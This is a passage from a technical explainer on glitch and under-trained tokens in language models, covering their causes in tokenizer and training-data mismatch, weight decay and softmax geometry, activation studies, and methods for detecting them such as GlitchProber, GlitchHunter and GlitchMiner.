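| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 |

The comparison between Pythia and OLMo is the most informative. The developers of the GPT-NeoX tokenizer built it from the Pile, a public collection of text, and Pythia's developers trained their model on the same collection. OLMo's developers reused the tokenizer but trained on different data, and their model has almost 13 times as many confirmed tokens. (The count for OLMo varies between 175 and 179, depending on which property of the embeddings one uses to select the candidates.)

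The tokens themselves fit this explanation. Land and Bartolo's examples for Pythia are "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which are evidently pieces of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". Using the same data for the tokenizer and the model doesn't prevent merge fragments, so one would expect a few to remain. OLMo has "FFIRMED" too, but also "medscimonit" and a wide range of punctuation sequences, which look like whole strings that were common in the Pile and rare in OLMo's data. According to token counts from OLMo's developers, the tokens whose embeddings looked untrained were indeed rare in training.

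The two models differ in other ways, however, including how they apply weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero during training. Pythia's developers applied it only to the embeddings in use at each step, while OLMo's developers applied it to all of them. If a token appears only rarely in OLMo's data, its input embedding shrinks between appearances, which may undo some of what the model has learned. In Pythia, the embedding keeps its value until the token appears again. Some of OLMo's 178 tokens might therefore have passed the test if its developers had handled weight decay as Pythia's did. Land and Bartolo suspected that this choice matters for rare tokens but knew of no systematic test of it in recent language models.

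In OLMo, more than 200 tokens made of spaces and line breaks are unreachable because other tokens for multiple spaces take precedence. Many of them nevertheless occurred in training, partly because a new version of the tokenizer software had changed its behavior. OLMo's training text therefore wasn't always tokenized the way later users' text is. These tokens can't account for the gap between the models, since Land and Bartolo left unreachable tokens out of the test.

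The two Gemma models share a tokenizer and a developer, yet the smaller one has four times as many confirmed tokens, so a model's size or training can evidently change the count a great deal. Different training data is still the best explanation for most of the gap between Pythia and OLMo, because it also explains which tokens failed, but other differences between the models may have contributed to the factor of 13.

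The same pattern is less clear among the models that use GPT-2's tokenizer. GPT-J and Phi-2, whose developers had no part in building that tokenizer, have more confirmed tokens than GPT-2 XL. This supports the idea that the difference between a model's training data and the tokenizer's data matters. However, GPT-2 uses tied embeddings and the other two don't, so Land and Bartolo had to select its candidate tokens differently.

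### Chinese advertising in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new tokenizer of about 200,000 entries, which uses fewer tokens than the old one for many languages other than English. Within days, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, published a list of the tokenizer's longest Chinese tokens. Most were phrases from gambling and pornography sites. According to MIT Technology Review, the longest advertises free Japanese porn videos. Experts blamed poor data cleaning, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

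In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of six experts review every Chinese token with more than two characters. The panel labeled 773 of them as polluted, including 459 related to gambling and 219 to pornography. The category is broad and also includes phrases such as "watch online". The paper gives conflicting figures for the polluted share of long Chinese tokens (over 23 percent in the abstract, 46.6 percent in a table), so the count is the safer figure to use. GPT-4's older vocabulary has no polluted long Chinese tokens. GPT-5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss still use the newer vocabulary, which does.

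These tokens cause the same kind of failure as " SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-4o repeated 54 percent of them correctly, compared with 96 percent of normal Chinese tokens. GPT-4 Turbo repeated all of them correctly because its older tokenizer splits the phrases into smaller, familiar pieces. The later GPT-4.1 still repeated only 52 percent correctly.

A page from mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages, suggests how such phrases become frequent. It is a normal Chinese news article with spam above and below it, and the name of one lottery game appears 67 times. A filter that scores a page by its main text could easily keep this one. If OpenAI built the tokenizer from pages like that and cleaned the model's training text more carefully, the phrases would have become tokens but then been rare in training.

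They probably didn't disappear completely. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a model given one of these tokens tends to answer with other spam phrases, which suggests that the phrases appeared together in its training text. BPE creates frequent tokens first, so they also used the tokens' numbers to estimate how much spam there was, and put pages related to one Japanese porn actress at about 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. But a token's number depends only on the tokenizer's corpus, so the estimate applies to the model's training text only if the two were similar, and the failures are a reason to doubt that.

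Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, looked for more direct evidence. The weights of GPT-oss are public, so he could measure the length of each token's embedding, which should shrink under weight decay if the token never occurs in training. He found 936 tokens with very short embeddings, about 2 units long. They were all reserved entries except for 13 single bytes and one strange byte sequence. The Chinese spam tokens had much longer embeddings, many of them around 200 units, which is longer than ordinary tokens usually have.

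If the spam tokens had never occurred in training, weight decay should have shrunk their embeddings as well. Finke raised this puzzle but didn't fully solve it. One commenter objected that many things affect an embedding's length, and that the argument assumes details of OpenAI's training that may not be public. The objection is fair, but the reserved entries are a good baseline for what an unused token looks like in this model, and the spam tokens look very different from them.

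Finke then asked several OpenAI models to translate the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and name their language, four times for each token. Of the 49 tokens in his table, GPT-5 got 18 right in all four attempts and 19 in none. Anthropic's Claude 4, which he used as a control, always answered correctly. A correct translation is strong evidence that the model saw the token in training, because the token's number contains no information about its characters.

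Finke also concluded that the tokens the models didn't recognize were probably absent from training. This is harder to accept, because those tokens had long embeddings in GPT-oss too. They may have occurred in the training data only in lists of spam phrases, from which a model can't learn much about their meaning. Some recognized tokens appear in GitHub projects that list words to block, and the models did somewhat better on tokens with more search hits on GitHub (a correlation of 0.45). As Finke noted, the correlation may only mean that those phrases are more common everywhere.

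His best-known example is from Abkhaz rather than Chinese. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The model seems to have learned roughly what the token means without being able to write it.

### Building a vocabulary with fewer such tokens

Developers can catch many of these problems before they train a model. Land and Bartolo recommend cleaning text identically for the tokenizer, training and later use, and building the tokenizer from data that represents the model's training text. They also advise checking the finished vocabulary for unreachable tokens and looking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run.

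Even a random sample of the training data can give a tokenizer undertrained tokens if the sample is too small. Chizhov and colleagues built their tokenizer from 36,052 files, a random 0.25 percent of their models' training data. A repetitive file that lands in such a sample carries about 400 times as much weight there as in the full data. When they trained a small model with the resulting vocabulary and tested the 646 tokens that looked least trained, 640 failed. Because nearly all of them failed, the vocabulary probably contains more undertrained tokens than the test found.

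Land and Bartolo had suggested limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count. Chizhov and colleagues developed a related idea for code. Ordinary BPE merges the pair with the highest frequency, F. Their most successful version merges the pair with the highest value of

F · log R · L

where R is the number of repositories that contain the pair and L is the number of programming languages. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a pair that occurs in only one repository scores zero, however often that repository repeats it. A pair that occurs 1,000 times in one language scores about 693 if it is spread over two repositories, and about 4,605 if it is spread over 100.

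With this rule, only 44 of 646 tokens failed. The new vocabulary also compressed unseen code slightly better than the old one. The models had 100 million parameters and were trained only on code, and nobody has yet reported the same test on a large general model.

Most of the remaining tokens were fragments such as "OOLEAN" and "trieve", from "BOOLEAN" and "retrieve". This rule does little against pieces of common words, because they occur in many repositories. Other methods deal with fragments directly. While building the vocabulary, *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) deletes a token if nearly all of its occurrences have just gone into a longer one. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) uses a variant of this method. In its example, "ween" is deleted after being merged with "bet", because 96 percent of its occurrences were part of that pair, above the cutoff of 90 percent.

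*Scaffold-BPE* (2024) keeps the fragments as temporary steps for building longer tokens but excludes them from the normal vocabulary. *AdaptBPE* (2026) distinguishes "actual" merges, whose results appear in the tokenized text, from "virtual" merges, which are only used to build longer tokens.

However, deleting fragments usually requires a different procedure for splitting text. In a comparison by Chizhov and colleagues, the method of *BPE Gets Picky* took more than 100 times as long as ordinary BPE to tokenize the same text, though the software used may account for much of the difference. Their own method only changes how the vocabulary is built and was as fast as ordinary BPE. They suggest combining it with a method that deletes fragments but haven't tested the combination.

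## What an under-trained token does inside the model

A model can read a token roughly correctly and still fail to write it, as GPT-5 apparently did with the Abkhaz word for "population". When a token is missing from the training text, training affects how the model reads it very differently from how the model writes it. Most of this difference follows from the softmax formula.

### The pushes an absent token receives

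At each position in the training text, the model gives a probability p_y to the token y that comes next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, L = −log p_y. The gradient of the loss with respect to token i's score is p_i − 1 if i is the correct token and p_i otherwise. If three tokens have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent and the first is correct, their gradients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. The optimizer moves against the gradient, so it raises the first score and lowers the other two.

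A score is the dot product of the final state h and the output embedding u_i, so the gradient for the output embedding of a wrong token is p_i times h. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each training example therefore changes the vector like this:

u_i ← u_i − η · p_i · h

A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct next token. At every position, training pushes its output embedding slightly away from the current final state, and never toward it. Over time, these pushes move the embedding away from the average final state, with more weight on the states where the token scored too high. They also lower the token's score in new contexts whose final states point in broadly the same direction as the earlier ones.

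With plain gradient descent, the push would fade as p_i falls. But most developers use Adam, an optimizer that divides each correction by the recent size of the gradients, so even a tiny push in a constant direction can keep moving a vector. Two absent tokens receive almost the same pushes, so their output embeddings end up pointing in similar directions. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) studied this effect in tokens that are rare rather than absent. In its experiments, freezing the embeddings of rare tokens during training was enough to make the embeddings of the whole vocabulary crowd together less.

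The input embedding gets far fewer corrections from the training text, because it gets them only where the token occurs. One pass through OpenWebText would correct the embedding for " practition" at most 13 times. A token absent from the text gets no corrections from it.

Only weight decay can still change it. In the usual version, each step multiplies the embedding by

1 − η · λ

where λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.99997. That looks harmless, but after 100,000 steps only about 5 percent of the original length is left. In practice, developers lower the learning rate as training goes on, so the embedding shrinks less. If the rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, about 19 percent is left.

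A token with a short embedding can still affect the model. Most transformers rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. Weight decay shortens an untrained token's embedding but leaves it pointing in its random starting direction, so after rescaling, the first layer receives almost the same input as it would have without decay. The unscaled embedding is also carried through the model, and each layer adds its output to it. A shorter embedding makes up less of that sum. An untrained token therefore acts more like a word with an arbitrary meaning than like a blank space, though the rest of the text can easily outweigh it.

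### Weight decay and tied tables

A token that never appears in training keeps its starting vector in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, where weight decay applies only to the embeddings in use, and in the first version of OLMo, which had no weight decay. In OLMo v1.7, weight decay applies to every embedding, and Land and Bartolo found that the input embeddings of untrained tokens were close to zero. They also found that the more often a token had occurred in training, the longer its embedding was, across the whole range from absent to very common tokens. This is good evidence that the derivation describes what happens in a real model.

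A rare token's input embedding can shrink considerably between appearances. With the constant settings above, a token that appears once every 10,000 steps loses about 26 percent of its input embedding's length each time.

In a tied model, training updates to a token's output embedding also change its input embedding. The embeddings of tokens absent from the training data start in random directions but all drift the same way. This should make these tokens hard for the model to tell apart, even when a user pastes one into a prompt.

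*MUTANT* (2025), a paper on a tokenizer for Indian languages, uses this drift to look for under-trained tokens in two small tied models. It adds dummy tokens that never occur in the training text, averages their embeddings, and looks for real tokens near that average. It finds far fewer in the model whose last 10 percent of vocabulary entries came from merging across word boundaries than in the one with ordinary BPE. A token close to the dummy tokens may cause the model to fail, but only prompting can show whether it does.

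Untied embedding tables also explain how Jamba could learn its opening marker well as an input and still be almost unable to produce it. The marker's input embedding gets plenty of training, but its output embedding gets the same updates as that of a token absent from the training data.

### Tokens that can never score highest

There is also a geometric reason why a model might be unable to say a token, and it has nothing to do with what the network has learned about the text. Take a model with five tokens and output embeddings of only two numbers: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (0.1, 0.1). The first four are the corners of a square, and the fifth is inside it. For three final states, the scores are:

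| Final state h | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | −3 | −4 | 0.7 |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.1 |

The fifth token never gets the highest score, even in the first row, where the final state points straight at it. No final state could make it score higher than all four corners, because its point (0.1, 0.1) is a weighted average of them, with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Its score is therefore the same weighted average of the corners' scores, which can't be higher than the highest of them.

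This holds in any number of dimensions. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A token inside the hull of the other tokens can never score highest, so the model never produces it at temperature 0. At temperature 1 the model can produce it, but only with limited probability. In the example, the fifth token reaches at most about 20.3 percent, at a final state where two corners have 23.9 percent each, while any corner can get arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

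Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved this bound and looked for its effects in small, older language models that were not transformers. They used an approximate method to find words inside the hull and recorded the highest probability each word reached on the training text. In a model with 50 dimensions, the top 500 interior words averaged 0.004 percent. A trigram model, which predicts a word from counts of the two words before it and has no such bound, averaged 20.7 percent. The effect weakened with more dimensions. In the stronger of their two model types, the average for interior words rose from 0.4 percent at 50 dimensions to 40 percent at 200.

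This seemed a promising explanation for glitch tokens, since many of them lie close to the centroid, which is deep inside the hull. Computing a hull in hundreds of dimensions is impractical, but one can choose random directions for the final state and see how a token ranks in each. In the five-token example, each corner ranks first in a quarter of all directions. The fifth token is never first or last, and it ranks third in about 87 percent of directions. A real token near the centroid should also rank near the middle in most random directions, while an ordinary token, used as a control, should range from top to bottom.

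Such a test measures how central a token is, but it can't prove that the token never scores highest. In a vocabulary of 50,257, a token scores highest in one of every 50,257 random directions on average, so a few thousand directions would miss most normal tokens too. The test also doesn't explain the odd strings far from the centroid, such as "inventoryQuantity" in the smallest GPT-2 and most of the odd strings in GPT-2 XL. The token farthest from the centroid is always a corner of the hull, so it must score highest for some final state.

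Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test of whether any final state can make a given token the top prediction. Their program starts with a final state equal to the token's own output embedding. If another token scores higher, the program reflects the state across the boundary between the two tokens, and repeats this until the chosen token scores highest. If this fails, a slower method either finds a state that works or proves that none exists.

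Grivas and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-2, and found that every token could score highest. The search was easy, averaging fewer than 1.2 steps per token. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more transformers and got the same result. Of the 143 translation models that Grivas and colleagues tested, 13 had tokens that could never score highest. Nearly all of these tokens were rare, and most were noise, such as single characters, but they also included the fragment "erecti", which the tokenizer produced only from misspellings and unusual medical words.

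The hull therefore can't be why GPT-2 fails on its glitch tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the test on GPT-3, but the hull is unlikely to be the cause there either. GPT-3 has the same vocabulary as GPT-2 but its embeddings have more dimensions, which generally makes interior points rarer.

### A direction that no final state takes

A token that could score highest for some final states will still never do so if the network doesn't produce those states. In the five-token example, (−1, 0) is a corner, so it scores highest whenever the final state points far enough to the left. Suppose the network only produces final states whose first number is 2 or more. Then (−1, 0) always scores −2 or less and (1, 0) always scores 2 or more, which keeps the probability of (−1, 0) below 2 percent for every prompt.

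Land and Bartolo think something like this happens to untrained tokens. The output embeddings of these tokens share a direction, so the network can give them all strongly negative scores at once by including a constant component in its final states. A score 20 points below the best token's would give such a token a probability of about two in a billion. They call this explanation a working hypothesis and didn't trace the component inside a model.

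The two accounts make different predictions. A token in the middle of the hull should get middling scores, while one that training has pushed away should rank near the bottom. A test that only checks whether a token's probability stays below 1 percent can't distinguish them. In its favor, the pushing account follows from the way models are trained and is compatible with the exact test on GPT-2. Grivas and colleagues suspected that some tokens might be very hard to produce because the network never learns to reach the right final state.

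Some models, such as GPT-J and Phi-2, can also suppress a token more simply, through a bias, which is a learned number added to the token's score in every context. The gradient for an absent token's bias is p_i, which is always positive, so gradient updates from the text can only lower the bias.

To repeat a token, the network also has to convert the token's input embedding into a final state that matches its output embedding. It learns this conversion from tokens that occur in the training text. In an untied model, an absent token has an input embedding that is still random and an output embedding that has drifted away, so there is no reason to expect the conversion to work for it. This would explain why GPT-J can copy a nonsense string made of familiar tokens but not " SolidGoldMagikarp".

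### Activations on glitch tokens and normal tokens

These arguments concern the two ends of the model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied the layers in between in *GlitchProber*. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens at temperature 0 and classed the 6,425 it failed to repeat as glitch tokens. They then randomly sampled the same number of normal tokens and recorded what happened in each layer when the model read the prompt.

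They compared three kinds of activations. Attention patterns show how strongly the current position draws on each earlier one. The other two are lists of numbers that Llama 2's feed-forward network computes and multiplies together. One, the gate, controls how much of the other, the data, gets through.

Attention values for normal tokens were mostly low and smoothly distributed, while those for glitch tokens were much more irregular in some parts of the model. In a two-dimensional reduction of the gate and data values, normal tokens formed a dense cluster and glitch tokens were widely scattered. Two other models showed similar differences. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the attention values were mainly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, they centered on about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

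They compared layers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must be shifted to match another. In Llama 2, the largest differences were in layers 19 to 31, the last 13 of 32. They concluded that a small disturbance in the early layers grows as it passes through the model.

However, the late layers prepare the answer, so we should expect them to differ somewhat between the group the model answers correctly and the group it answers wrongly, whatever caused the mistakes. The two groups probably also contain different kinds of tokens, since whole English words are easier to repeat than fragments or rare characters, and the comparison doesn't control for this.

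The comparison may also be weak evidence about under-training. A fifth of Llama 2's vocabulary (6,425 tokens) failed the repetition prompt, but Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 of the 639 most suspicious tokens in the model's base version. Most of the 6,425 may have had enough training and failed for other reasons.

Zhang and colleagues used the differences to build a detector, also called GlitchProber. It tests a random 10 percent of the vocabulary with the repetition prompt, trains a classifier on the activations, and applies the classifier to the remaining tokens. It then tests each flagged token with the repetition prompt. On five models, the detector found 64 percent of the glitch tokens and took an average of 89 minutes, compared with almost 27 hours for testing every token on several tasks.

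The reported 100 percent precision means little, because the last step removes every false alarm by applying the same test that defines a glitch token. Without that step, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from an average of 0.86 to 0.52, though the paper's main comparison gives 0.78 for the full method. The activations therefore contain information about which tokens will fail, but glitch tokens and normal tokens overlap far more than they appear to in the scatter plots.

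The repair experiment is more informative because it changes the activations instead of only observing them. The researchers found neurons that were active on more than 99 percent of normal tokens and others that were never active on them. While the model processed a glitch token, they added a fixed amount to the first group's activations and divided the second group's by a fixed factor. In Llama 2 they did this in layers 19 to 28, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective.

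| Model | Glitch tokens repaired |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 62.6% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 48.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37.6% |

The adjustment is the same for every glitch token in a model, so it contains no information about which token the model should repeat. If the model then repeats the right one, that information must already have been present. For about half of these tokens, the model therefore failed because something later in the computation kept it from using the information.

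The repair modestly lowered Llama 2's scores, from 45.3 to 41.7 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 31.5 to 30.1 percent on a set of school math problems. Fine-tuning the model on 3,000 repetition examples did much more damage, lowering its MMLU score to 22.9 percent, no better than guessing among four options.

### Why "distribute"?

None of this explains why a model replaces a token with one particular word. Adam Scherlis, who had examined GPT-2's embeddings before the discovery, offered an early guess about ChatGPT. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so some embeddings have to overlap. Training keeps common tokens apart because confusing them would cause frequent errors, but it does little to separate a token that hardly ever occurs. He suspected that "distribute" had the closest vector to " SolidGoldMagikarp".

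Scherlis's favorite demonstration was to ask ChatGPT whether the writer G. K. Chesterton had wanted to " SolidGoldMagikarp" the wealth of industrial civilization. Chesterton did argue for distributing property more widely, and ChatGPT answered as if the question had said "distribute". The question doesn't ask the model to repeat anything, so this result, like text-davinci-003's list of associated words, suggests that the model misreads the token. Scherlis also got "disperse" once or twice.

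Distance alone probably doesn't explain which word the model confuses the token with. In GPT-J, four tokens are even closer to the centroid than " SolidGoldMagikarp", so all four must be within 0.126 of that token, while a typical word is at least 0.93 away from it. If only distance mattered, GPT-J should confuse the token with others near the centroid more readily than with an English verb. GPT-3's embeddings may be arranged differently, or the direction of the vector may matter more than its position, since the layers rescale their inputs. Either way, a nearly random vector will resemble some words more than others, and the model will respond to the resemblance.

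That might account for an arbitrary but stable substitute. The evasions also make some sense. If the token contributes little, the prompt resembles a request to repeat something that isn't there, and "I can't hear you" is a natural reply. The insults are harder to explain, as are themes such as the AI references that " petertodd" drew from text-davinci-003. The token's vector could have started near such a theme by chance, or a handful of training texts could have moved it there. To tell which, one would need the embeddings from different stages of GPT-3's training, or several models trained from different random starts on the same text.

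### Different answers at temperature 0

Rumbelow and Watkins reasonably guessed that rounding errors caused the answers to vary at temperature 0, and later research has added detail.

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A language model adds up millions of numbers, and the fastest programs choose the order based on the shape of the data.

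*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes work by Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, on how this leads to different answers. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the size of the batch depends on who else is using the server, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores from one minute to the next. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same account.

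Whether such a difference can change the top token depends on how close the two highest scores are. At temperature 1, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If one token has 33 percent and another 32 percent, the gap is about 0.03. If one has 99.99 percent, its lead over any other token is at least 9.2. bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, represents scores between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so rounding can easily reverse the order in the first case but practically never in the second.

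For " SolidGoldMagikarp", rounding could plausibly have decided between "disperse" and "distribute" in the base model code-davinci-002, where the two were about equally likely. The answer should have been stable in text-davinci-002, where "dis" had a probability close to 1. A single early change can also alter the rest of an answer. The two replies to " guiActiveUn", one about a robot and the other about a banana, differ right after "You are".

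It is less clear why near-ties should be especially common with glitch tokens. The right answer usually has almost all the probability when a model can repeat a token, but otherwise the probability may be spread over many poor alternatives, and the top two will often be close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations on several types of hardware and found that models whose probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to them.

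It also found that shorter answers vary less, because each additional token is another chance for a change. If the top candidates are nearly tied for 1 percent of the tokens, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one near-tie. A correct repetition is usually only a few tokens long, while some of the strange replies ran to whole paragraphs, so part of the difference in variability may come from length alone. Nobody seems to have recorded the gaps between the top scores for both glitch tokens and ordinary tokens in answers of the same length, though this would be easy to do with GPT-2 or GPT-J.

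## How glitch tokens are found and counted

The most direct way to find glitch tokens is to ask a model to repeat every entry in its vocabulary, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with GPT-3. This is slow. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* estimates that a full pass takes more than a week for a typical model, so most researchers first look for signs that a token is likely to fail, and then test only the tokens that show them. They disagree about which signs to look for and what counts as failing, and their counts range from less than a hundredth of a percent of the vocabulary to almost a fifth of it.

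### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

Land and Bartolo first use the tokenizer to set aside unreachable tokens and tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes, since a program can't reliably build prompts from either. They then rank the rest by their embeddings, because tokens absent from training tend to have short input embeddings, and their output embeddings tend to share a direction.

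If the model has separate tables, the score of token i is the length of its input embedding e_i:

‖e_i‖ = √(e_i1² + e_i2² + … + e_id²)

The sum runs over the d numbers in the embedding, and the shortest embeddings are the most suspicious. The score can be computed without knowing which tokens are unused, but whether it works depends on how the model was trained. It didn't work for the first version of OLMo, which was trained without weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings instead.

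They also need the output embeddings in tied models. For this they first pick a set R of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as reserved entries, and average their embeddings:

u_ref = (1 / |R|) · Σ u_i, summed over the tokens in R

The score of any other token is its cosine distance from this average:

d_i = 1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (‖u_i‖ · ‖u_ref‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. For example, if the average is (1, 0), a token at (10, 1) has a distance of about 0.005, and one at (3, 4) has a distance of 0.4. The first is the suspected glitch token, even though it is farther from the average in ordinary distance.

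In Google's Gemma models, all the embeddings are very similar, which could hide the differences that matter. Land and Bartolo tried to correct for this by either subtracting the average embedding from every row or removing the strongest common direction. In Gemma 2B, the first correction raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, and the second lowered it to 2,889. Neither was consistently better across models, so they kept the simple formula.

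### Confirming the suspects

A low score only makes a token a candidate, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2 percent with three prompts, which also work on base models. The first shows a device that copies its input exactly, with 19 completed examples that all use the token. The second is a question to an assistant about what the token means, after a sample answer that begins by quoting the word in question. The third repeats the token nine times.

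The model continues each of the three prompts by three tokens at temperature 0, and the program records the suspect token's highest probability across these nine positions. If that probability is below 1 percent, Land and Bartolo count the token as confirmed.

This is a demanding definition of failure. A model that gives the right token a 2 percent chance and a wrong one 98 percent would almost always answer wrongly, but the token would still pass the test. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens pass and still cause incorrect behavior. The test also flags some tokens that the model has learned well. For example, a model with a strong bias toward English may keep translating a foreign word instead of copying it.

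To find out how many tokens the ranking misses, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens in OLMo v1.7. Of these, 191 failed, and 175 of the 191 were among the 993 most suspicious, so testing 2 percent of the vocabulary caught about 92 percent of the failures. Roughly one suspect in six failed, compared with one in 3,000 of the other tokens. (The paper's main results table gives 178 instead of 175, probably because the count varies slightly with the way of ranking.)

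That is a very good result for a method that takes so little compute. But it comes from one model, and the 92 percent applies only to failures under the 1 percent rule.

The results for other models vary a great deal:

| Model | Confirmed / tested | Share of tested tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 6 / 1,280 | 0.5% | 0.009% |
| Command R+ | 75 / 5,012 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
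| Command R | 306 / 5,012 | 6% | 0.12% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 53 / 637 | 8% | 0.17% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 128 / 968 | 13% | 0.26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 462 / 2,540 | 18% | 0.36% |
| Yi 9B | 245 / 1,278 | 19% | 0.38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 556 / 2,540 | 22% | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 / 2,966 | 83% | 1.6% |

Land and Bartolo report that glitch tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1 percent of a model's vocabulary. Their count for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because they stopped testing at 2 percent of the vocabulary, when most of the tokens they tested were still failing. The cutoff that worked well for OLMo would have to be higher for a model like Qwen1.5.

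Larger models often have fewer confirmed tokens than smaller ones with the same vocabulary. Command R+ is three times the size of Command R but has a quarter as many. Llama 2 is an exception, with 20 at 7 billion parameters and 32 at 70 billion.

### Searching by cluster and by uncertainty

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* introduced another detector, GlitchHunter, which relies on the observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. It links each token to its nearest neighbors and divides the resulting network into clusters. It then runs a statistical test on each cluster to decide whether it contains glitch tokens, discards the clusters that don't, and repeats the process with the remaining tokens until nothing changes.

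On eight open models, GlitchHunter found an average of 63 percent of the glitch tokens, using about 73 percent fewer queries than a full search. The 63 percent isn't comparable to Land and Bartolo's 92 percent, because GlitchHunter searched for tokens that fail a test that is much easier to fail, and many of these tokens probably have ordinary embeddings.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, use the model's uncertainty instead. They start to write the answer to a repetition request on the model's behalf, stop just before the token, and measure the entropy of the model's prediction:

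H = −Σ p_v · log p_v

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. If there are four possible tokens at 25 percent each, the entropy is 1.39. If one is at 97 percent and the other three are at 1 percent each, it is 0.17.

Calculating the entropy for every token would take as long as a full search, so GlitchMiner estimates it. The program starts from one token, c, and finds the 32 tokens whose embeddings are closest. For each neighbor t, it assumes that entropy changes in a straight line between the two embeddings:

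H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e_t − e_c)

GlitchMiner uses the gradient ∇H(c) to estimate how the entropy changes as the embedding moves away from c. This estimate is only good over short distances, so the search stays among close neighbors. GlitchMiner computes the actual entropy of the eight neighbors with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest entropy.

Wu and colleagues count a token as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it with all three of their prompts. A failure here means that some other token is the most likely answer, which is easier to meet than Land and Bartolo's 1 percent rule. They compared how many glitch tokens each method found in its first 2,000 tries:

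| Model | GlitchHunter | Embedding length | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

On average, GlitchMiner found 11 percent more glitch tokens than ranking by embedding length, Land and Bartolo's method for untied models. GlitchHunter did surprisingly badly given its reported recall of 63 percent. It sorts tokens into clusters and doesn't rank them, so comparing the first 2,000 may be unfair.

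In Qwen2.5, ranking tokens by embedding length found almost as many failures as any method could have in 2,000 tries, so under-training probably explains most of them. In Llama 2, GlitchMiner found nearly three times as many failures as this ranking did, which means many of these tokens don't have especially short embeddings. They may have had plenty of training and fail for another reason.

GlitchMiner has a blind spot of its own. Some models are very sure of the wrong answer, as text-davinci-002 was with " SolidGoldMagikarp". The entropy of such a prediction is close to zero, so a search for uncertainty would pass over one of the most famous glitch tokens. (GlitchProber, by Zhang and colleagues, looks for unusual activations instead and doesn't depend on the model being uncertain.)

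### Repeat, spell and count

All these methods can use repetition as their final test, but GlitchHunter also tests whether the model can spell the token with hyphens between the letters and give its length in characters. The prompt for each task includes a few solved examples and the beginning of an answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string". A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails any of these three tasks.

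They applied this to seven models that use three vocabularies totaling 182,517 entries, and collected 7,895 glitch tokens. (The paper attributes this number to the repetition task in one place and to all three tasks in another.) Three of the researchers then sorted the wrong answers by type. In the repetition task, the most common type was a string of arbitrary symbols in response to a token made of punctuation. These answers made up 30 percent of the failures in Llama-2-7b-chat and 80 percent in GPT-3.5.

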